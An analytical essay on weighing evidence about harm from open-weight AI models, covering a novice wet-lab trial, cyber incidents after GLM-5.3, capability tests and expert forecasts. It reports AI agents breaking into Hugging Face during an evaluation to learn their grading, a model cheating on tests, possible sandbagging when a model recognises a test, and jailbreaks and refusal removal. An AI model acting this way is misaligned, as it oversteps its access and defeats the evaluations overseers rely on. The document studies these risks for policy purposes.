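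In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that a lack of evidence counts only when people had a high chance of finding some. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such a chance, but they still draw conclusions from what is missing. The likelihood ratio partly meets this objection, since it gives a lack of observed harm a little weight even when any harm would probably have gone unnoticed. Brewer instead argues that an absence is useful because it prompts researchers to investigate the assumptions around a hypothesis. After a month with no observed harm from an open-weight model, for example, they could ask whether criminals lack the hardware to run it, prefer closed models they have already learned to trick, or are still experimenting. If they are still experimenting, the next six months may be much worse.

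### The rule of three

If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, then its probability in each trial is, with 95 percent confidence, no more than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It holds because an event with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of not occurring in any of the *n* trials, and this chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*.

The rule works well for common harms. Suppose investigators examined 300 break-ins at companies closely enough to identify any AI model the attackers had used, and found no open-weight model in any of them. They could conclude that open-weight models probably play a part in at most 1 percent of similar break-ins. A lack of news reports doesn't support that conclusion, because nobody knows in how many cases investigators could have identified the model.

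The rule is useless for rare catastrophes. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of deaths from open models that could help amateurs make biological weapons implied that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Showing by observation alone that the yearly chance of such a pandemic is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without one. The likelihood ratio is no more helpful. If a dangerous model adds a 0.3 percent chance of a pandemic each year, a year without one lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 30 percent to 29.94 percent.

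Past models must also be similar to a new model for their record to count as evidence of its safety. Ten years without observed harm from models that could not guide a novice through making a virus are no evidence about the first model that can. Anyone assessing the risk of a rare disaster therefore has to study more frequent events, such as small or failed attacks, or test whether people can complete individual steps of an attack with a model's help.

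### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied those steps directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models' safety classifiers were off, which makes the trial more relevant to open weights, because people who download a model can also run it without classifiers.

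The participants worked alone, without instructions, on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent).

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that AI cut the chance of success by about three-quarters, or that it multiplied the chance by 2.6, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to about 17 percent.

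The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculated that, at the rate they observed, the trial had a 64 percent chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. If AI made no difference, the trial would have found no significant effect at least 95 percent of the time.

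The likelihood ratio in favour of no effect is thus only about 1.5. Someone who thought a doubling had a 30 percent probability, and otherwise expected no effect, should lower that to about 22 percent. The exact counts justify a somewhat larger change, because the group with AI did slightly worse. Still, this calculation is easier to defend than one about real-world attacks, where nobody can work out in advance how likely an effect is to show up.

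Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks.

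When the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. It also measures an average over tasks, whereas an attacker has to complete every step.

The trial left out some difficult parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. But the novices had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and AI has improved a lot since the summer of 2025.

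The policy consequences depend on who bears the burden of proof. If a government had to show that these models gave novices substantial help, the trial would not be enough to justify a restriction. Under a rule-out standard, it would not be enough to justify publication either, unless the standard tolerated an effect as large as the upper end of the interval.

### Five quiet weeks after GLM-5.3

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, posted on 30 October, Lambert (2026) returns to an argument he made on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* and quotes the earlier post's main passage. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of hacking ability that made Claude Mythos Preview alarming in April, yet he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". From this he concluded that even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos, the world would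 have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would speed up existing trends without creating a new kind of danger.

Lambert described the warnings about open models as a falsifiable prediction that looked likely to fail. But different people had predicted different things. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. If this means that attackers would cripple major systems within weeks, everyone would notice, even before anyone identified the model involved. Five weeks without a visible disaster are therefore substantial evidence against that prediction. If such a disaster had an 80 percent chance of becoming visible in that time, seeing none would lower an initial probability of 30 percent to about 8 percent.

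Anthropic was more cautious, writing in April that hacking abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". In September Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, and judged that the model significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. These claims are about ability and about damage that might build up over months. Even if they are true, a 10 percent chance of seeing the damage within five weeks seems more realistic, so the lack of observed damage was very weak evidence against them. Lambert's reply was good against the most extreme warnings but not against the moderate ones.

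Vague warnings cause some of this confusion. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a criticism by Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, of a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin called it "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work or how the agents would escape the police. Amodei's warning concerned rogue agents, not open weights, but the objection applies to both. If nobody sets out the steps of a predicted attack, it is hard to say what people should have seen by a given date.

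### The October disclosures

Within weeks of Lambert's first post, security researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including one called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a service for storing code. People began to call the month "Black October". On 25 October, in their podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open models.

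Five days later Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost. He also gave more credit to AI safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He wrote that the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services.

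The disclosures are weak evidence about harm from open models. A disclosure reports a flaw that someone has found, often so that others can fix it. Defenders were already finding many flaws with closed models. The organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos had found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues. Disclosures would probably have risen in the autumn of 2026 even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3.

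Open models can find serious software flaws. Lambert describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He points out that a criminal would still have to lure people to the site, and that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. These extra steps support his view that ability does not immediately turn into harm, but they are also a reason to expect a delay between a model's release and the first attacks that anyone can trace to it.

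Successful defence can also make a dangerous model look safe. Lambert cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain, and takes this as a sign that the system is working. If those teams prevented most attacks, the small number of successful ones would be evidence of good defence rather than of a harmless model. The teams' extra work would also count as part of the harm.

### Which attacks involved open models

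Reports of harm need the same scrutiny as a lack of reports. Suppose headlines about "AI-powered attacks" are 90 percent likely if open models are dangerous, but still 60 percent likely if open models are not, because criminals also use closed models and journalists are interested in AI. Seeing the headlines should then raise an initial 30 percent probability of danger to only 39 percent.

An attack on the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets on 11 October shows how a poorly supported claim of AI involvement can spread. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that AI agents "may have" helped with it. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, found that the web page Marcus cited did not mention AI agents. He also quotes a Politico report in which security experts said the hackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Lawson, who has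 studied the language of cybersecurity debates, accuses Marcus of treating very different threats as one and of using vague wording that lets readers supply the missing connection.

Lawson's criticism of Marcus's French example is convincing because the experts offered a more likely explanation. Without that explanation, the lack of any sign of AI would have been weaker evidence, since Lawson was writing only 12 days after the attack. The criticism does not show that AI was absent from the other incidents Marcus listed.

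Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) also combine unlike events in *Cybersecurity Monday*. They argue that the public is ignoring the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. Their list of recent incidents includes both the theft of $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and a halt to American flights caused by a router upgrade. The list illustrates how much depends on fragile software, but it is not a count of AI attacks, let alone attacks with open models. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years, so a theft from one of them is weak evidence that anything has changed.

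Some of the best-documented AI attacks of 2026 involved closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Investigators could reconstruct the incident partly because OpenAI ran the agents itself. Counting only attacks that have been firmly traced to a model may therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones simply because there are better records of what they did.

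The attacks on Japanese companies in the autumn are the most plausible case of harm involving open models. On 19 October the Japanese security company GMO reported finding six sets of attack equipment aimed specifically at Japanese firms. News outlets differed in how confidently they described its findings. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that attackers might have used an AI tool with links to China. According to Diário de Notícias' *Japão deteta utilização de ferramenta chinesa de inteligência artificial em ciberataques*, GMO had confirmed that the attackers used such a tool against about 20 companies.

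Japan's government announced emergency measures in early November after intruders broke into dozens of companies and public agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026). A later investigation found about 1,000 servers around the world that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October. Most of them hosted tools such as Artex, which look for weaknesses and steal configuration files, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

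This is much better evidence than a headline about "AI-powered" hacking, because investigators found the tools on the attackers' servers. But a Chinese hacking tool does not necessarily run on downloaded weights, since it can also send its requests to a company's hosted model. According to Lawson's summary of Marcus's list, the Japanese government believes that the attackers may have used Chinese models. Many leading Chinese models are open, so this makes it more likely that the attackers used an open model, but it does not identify one.

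Investigators who gain access to the servers could check whether they contain model weights or connect to a hosted service. If they found GLM-5.3, they would still have to estimate its marginal risk by asking what the attackers would have done without it. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) concludes that AI helped attackers work on a larger scale, but that their success still depended on old systems and weak security. Axios reported that some criminals were already buying stolen access to closed models. Publishing the weights added little harm if the attackers could have used such access to hit the same companies at the same speed. It added much more if open weights let them attack hundreds more companies, or keep going after a closed provider would have banned them.

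## What tests of a model can prove about future harm

When a model is new, there are no past attacks to study, so developers and governments rely heavily on tests of what it can do. A test can show that a model writes working exploits or answers hard questions about viruses. Whether anyone will do serious damage with it also depends on attackers and defenders, whom most tests leave out.

### From a test score to harm

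A high score leads to harm only if several other things are true:

1. The model can do in the real world what it did in the test.
2. Someone who has the model wants to cause harm and tries.
3. Existing defences fail to stop them.
4. The attack does serious damage.

Tests can give partial evidence about a model's real-world ability, and how much they give depends on their design. CyberGym tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Z.ai reported scores of 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Someone who looked only at CyberGym would have thought the two models about equally dangerous.

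Even finding flaws is harder in practice than a score suggests. The technology company noze points out that the CyberGym paper reports 759 crashes that yielded only 9 confirmed new flaws after manual checks. Anthropic also explains that showing a bug exists does not show that anyone could cause harm with it. ExploitBench comes closer to a real attack. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and checks for 16 separate abilities, up to running the attacker's own code. But the tester gives the model both the faulty software and the patch that repairs it, while a real attacker may have to find the flaw first.

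Z.ai reported finding more than 2,400 flaws in everyday software. These are better evidence of real-world ability than a benchmark score, although outsiders cannot yet check most of them. The flaws came from 269 projects, and 1,097 were of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The gap between test and practice may be wider in biology. Some models outperform experts on written virology tests, yet the trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit in the laboratory.

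Evidence about attackers has to come from outside these tests. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. Nobody has comparable evidence about people who would use a model to start a pandemic. Defences are also hard to test, partly because a new model can strengthen them. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web.

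An example shows how much a test can contribute. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a model's hacking ability carries over to real targets. If it does, there is a 20 percent chance that a capable group attempts a major attack within a year, and a 10 percent chance that the attempt succeeds and does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 billion = $180 million

A perfect test that confirmed the model could carry out the attack would raise the expected harm only to $200 million. If the chance of an attempt were 2 percent instead of 20, the expected harm would fall to $18 million, and no test of the model could show which probability was right. But a test that showed the model could not carry out the attack would reduce the expected harm to zero. Ruling out a danger is therefore the hardest use of a test, but potentially the most valuable.

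### Lower and upper bounds

A test of the released model gives a *lower bound* on its ability, meaning the model can do at least this much. It may be able to do more if someone words the request differently, gives it better tools or allows it more attempts. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's testers used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to set out its answers to mathematics problems. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

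The number of attempts can matter even more. UK AISI allowed models five attempts at each of its narrow hacking tasks. If a model has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 23 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. An attacker working on downloaded software can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the computing.

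A model's refusals also hide what it is able to do. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes a model's capability as the limit of the help it could give, and its safeguards as what determines how much of that help it gives. CAISI called its results on GLM-5.2's safeguards a lower bound on misuse because its testers had tried only different ways of asking and had not removed the refusals.

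Someone arguing to restrict a model often needs only a lower bound on what it can do. A model that builds a working exploit in a fair test has that ability, and later tests can only add to its known abilities. A developer who has to show that releasing the model is low-risk needs an upper bound, meaning evidence that nobody could get a dangerous ability out of it. No test can strictly provide one, because nobody can try every modification, and someone may invent better tools after the weights are public. Evaluators can instead estimate what a skilled, well-funded person could get the model to do by modifying it.

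### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI made such an estimate before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a released model refuses unsafe requests, because determined attackers can modify the model. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to make one version of gpt-oss stop refusing and to make others as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

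They used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three leading open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, for comparison. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The open models served as the baseline for marginal risk.

The original gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. With the refusals removed, it scored higher than human experts on those questions, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The modified version was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better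 than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. The model already answered every request in these tests, and when it failed, it was usually because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They noted that a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching open-source code, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

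OpenAI's researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk, and wrote that the findings "contributed to our decision" to release it. They reasoned partly that the modified version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall, and o3 was below the High threshold. This reasoning depends on how well the tests track the threshold. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for important steps, and none measured whether a novice did better in a laboratory with the model's help. OpenAI was also already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the threshold.

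The comparison with other open models is more persuasive, because its main bias counts against release. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training, so they probably overestimated how far the modified gpt-oss was ahead. But they also used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and acknowledged that they might have missed some of gpt-oss's ability. On one biology test, even the unmodified gpt-oss clearly outscored all three of the other open models. Scientists had written the test's questions from laboratory procedures that could not be found online, so no model could have memorised the answers. That test may be a better guide to new ability than the tests on which the models scored similarly.

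The study also gives a reason for caution about filtering training data. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without those cuts. Mild filtering seems to have made little difference, but more thorough filtering might still work.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's standard was a "moving target", tied to the company's own framework and without external oversight. Wallace and colleagues recognised the problem of a rising baseline and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. The objection about oversight is harder to answer. SecureBio helped with the tests and other outsiders commented on the project, but OpenAI set the threshold and decided whether gpt-oss met it. Still, the study is much better evidence than a refusal rate because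 it specifies the attacker's budget and skills, so critics can argue that real attackers would have more.

### Different assessors of Z.ai's models

Several organisations with different interests tested the models that Z.ai published in June and August 2026. Z.ai wants customers to think its models are capable. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI, SaferAI is a safety non-profit, and Anthropic sells closed models.

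| Assessor | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8; no results for hacking or safeguards | Close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws, well behind at exploiting them |
| CAISI | Hacking ability similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February; safeguards mixed | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |
| SaferAI | A few months behind leading closed models; refused no hazardous task | Not covered |
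| Anthropic | Not covered | Nearly as many working exploits as Claude Mythos Preview; weak safeguards |

The assessors broadly agree about how capable Z.ai's models are. All of them place the models near the leading closed ones, though usually some months behind. Z.ai and Anthropic are competitors, yet both describe GLM-5.3 as strong at hacking. Their two accounts, together with CAISI's, are harder to dismiss as marketing than either company's account alone.

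Anthropic's main figures are also too imprecise to show which model is better at building exploits. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's. It would probably be wider if the models tried the same flaws repeatedly. The figures do show that GLM-5.3 was close to the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

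Outside assessors found the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 weak. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious questions about hacking, while SaferAI reported no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks. Wording probably explains much of the difference. CAISI had written its questions so that the harmful purpose was obvious, and when it gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-building tasks without such wording, the model refused none. Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of its attempts.

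Independent testers are most valuable where the developer has left something out or has a reason to overstate its model's abilities. Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, so CAISI supplied that evidence. CAISI also disputed Z.ai's claim about coding. On a private test that the model could not have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the two Z.ai had compared it with. To check that it had set the model up correctly, CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores on other tests.

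Independent testing does not help if everyone relies on the same flawed test, or if they score it differently. CAISI and Z.ai both used ExploitBench, whose 41 vulnerabilities all come from one piece of software. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent, and NIST reported 32 percent for Kimi K3 a month later. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, but it combined everything the model achieved over three versions of its results for each task, which tends to raise the score. Some of the increase over the earlier scores is still real. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

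The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks than ExploitBench covers. It reported in October that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A year earlier, gpt-oss had completed none of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. The scenarios were different, so the two results do not measure the rate of progress, but they show that a reassuring result for one open model may not hold for another tested only a year later.

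### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. If the model looks up a solution instead of working one out, a high score is poor evidence that it could attack a system with no solution to look up. OpenAI tried to prevent this in its gpt-oss study by blocking websites that contained answers to the hacking puzzles, and saw no cheating through the browser.

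Models can also appear less dangerous than they are. A model that recognises a test might refuse more requests than usual or perform below its real ability. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

This affects evidence of safety much more than evidence of danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails 10 percent of the time. After a failure, the official should lower the estimate to about 4 percent. Now suppose a dangerous model also has a 30 percent chance of recognising the test and deliberately failing. It would then fail 37 percent of the time, and a failure should lower the official's estimate only to about 14 percent. A genuine success would be just as convincing as before.

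Testers who have the weights can train a model further to succeed at a task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This training probably makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, but nobody can be sure that it reveals every ability. Private tests and realistic settings should help too, although realistic attack tests are expensive to build and have to stay isolated from real systems.

### How few open models get suitable tests

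Most developers of open models have not gathered evidence of this quality. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluations mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. Their review for RAND covered 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria for evaluating open models, and most met none.

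A lack of alarming test results is weak evidence of safety for most open models, because their developers had not tested for danger in the right way. Some of those models may still have been too weak to cause serious harm. A regulator that made the four criteria a condition of publication would have held back 36 of the 37 families until someone had done more tests.

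## Expert judgement and forecasts as evidence

Tests of a model cannot show how many people would try to misuse it, and past records are little help with attacks that nobody has carried out. Researchers therefore ask experts for estimates. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to assess the risks of power plants, and several research groups now apply it to AI.

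### How a structured elicitation works

SaferAI, one of the organisations that tested GLM-5.2, uses the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The organisers first choose the experts. For AI-assisted hacking, they look for people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, a fairly small group. They then write a question that events could settle. "Are open models dangerous?" is unsuitable because two people could agree about everything that happened and still answer differently.

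Small details in the wording of a forecasting question can determine whether an event counts. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly surveys a group of AI specialists called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

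Next, each expert studies the background material and answers alone, so that nobody follows the most senior person. Experts give their lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. An expert might give a range of 0.05 to 2 percent and a best guess of 0.3 percent, with 80 percent confidence in the range. Thinking about the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

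The experts then see one another's estimates and reasons and discuss them with a moderator. They do not have to agree. The discussion is mainly for sharing evidence and checking whether everyone understood the question the same way. Afterwards each expert privately revises their estimate, and the organisers combine the final estimates into one.

Organisers can still make mistakes when they report the results. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute once asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers objected.

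### Combining the answers

The method of combining expert estimates can change the decision. Suppose five experts put the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.01, 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 0.1 percent. The geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, is about 0.25 percent. The arithmetic mean is about 2.2 percent. Under the 2 percent threshold for restriction used earlier, an official who used the arithmetic mean would restrict the model, while one who used the median or geometric mean would allow its release.

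The arithmetic mean is the correct probability if one of the five experts is right and nobody knows which. But it depends heavily on the most worried expert, without whom it would be only 0.3 percent. The median is much less sensitive to one eccentric answer, but this also means it would be the same if the most worried expert had said 0.2 percent instead of 10. The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are all roughly guessing the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

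Researchers combine expert estimates in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians, while SaferAI's risk models sample each expert's numbers with equal probability, which amounts to an arithmetic average. Their results are therefore not directly comparable. An agency that commissions estimates should choose the method before seeing the estimates, because otherwise it can pick whichever method supports the decision it prefers.

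### Cooke's method

All three methods treat the experts as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who do better on test questions. The experts answer these alongside the real question, and the organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. For each test question, the experts give a low, a middle and a high value. They should choose these so that the true answer has a 5 percent chance of being below the low value, 50 percent of being below the middle one, and 95 percent of being below the high one.

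Cooke's method then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration is too poor may get a weight of zero.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions:

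| Where the true answers fell | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 1 | 2 |
| Between low and middle | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 5 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |

Half the answers fell outside B's ranges, when only about one in ten should have. Even if B's narrower ranges earned twice A's information score, A would receive about 96 percent of the weight, so an expert who is often wrong gains little from being precise.

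This is hard to apply to AI because there are few suitable test questions. Organisers can ask about laboratory results or past outbreaks, but an expert who does well on those may be no better at judging how many terrorists would use an open model.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The institute's 2025 study of biological risk involved 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of whom had doctorates, and 22 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains, they estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI and for several precautions. These are some of the median expert's answers:

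| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4 percent |

The last figure is encouraging, but a restrictor cannot attribute the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 percent to closed weights alone. The AI safeguards were a single package, in which the law required leading models to be closed and companies protected them against *jailbreaks*, meaning prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The two measures belong together, since anyone who has the weights can remove the protections, but the figure does not separate their effects. The DNA screening would also stop some people who used open models.

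The experts were badly wrong about timing. Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent on the same test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities.

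If the experts' forecasts are taken literally, their median estimate should then have risen from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. However, when the institute later surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters, their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, for a slightly broader definition of a major outbreak. The second group may have been less worried, or people may overestimate how much a hypothetical test result would change their minds. Either way, the 1.5 percent figure deserves less confidence than the baseline.

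Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal estimates. If AI has matched top virologists by early 2026, it has probably also gained other abilities faster than expected. An expert might raise the forecast partly because of those abilities, so the 1.2-point difference may not be the risk that virology skills alone would add.

### Checking forecasts against a laboratory trial

The institute ran its second survey to find out how well people could predict the laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median forecasts with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks:

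| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| All forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Virologists' forecast | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because people who do laboratory work every day forget how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but even the superforecasters overestimated how much AI would help.

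AI passed a difficult virology test sooner than the surveyed forecasters expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory less than they expected. The two surveys therefore do not show that experts always exaggerate the risks of AI or always play them down.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change was reasonable, because the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a new trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, and their median forecast rose to 0.7 percent.

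Parry and colleagues also ranked the forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions with known outcomes, which is close to Cooke's idea. The best 15 had originally put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. That difference is small compared with the overall disagreement, since a quarter of all the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more.

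### Disagreements that discussion did not settle

In 2022 the institute tested whether people who disagree about catastrophes can persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for four months and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The two groups still disagreed widely about the risks from AI at the end.

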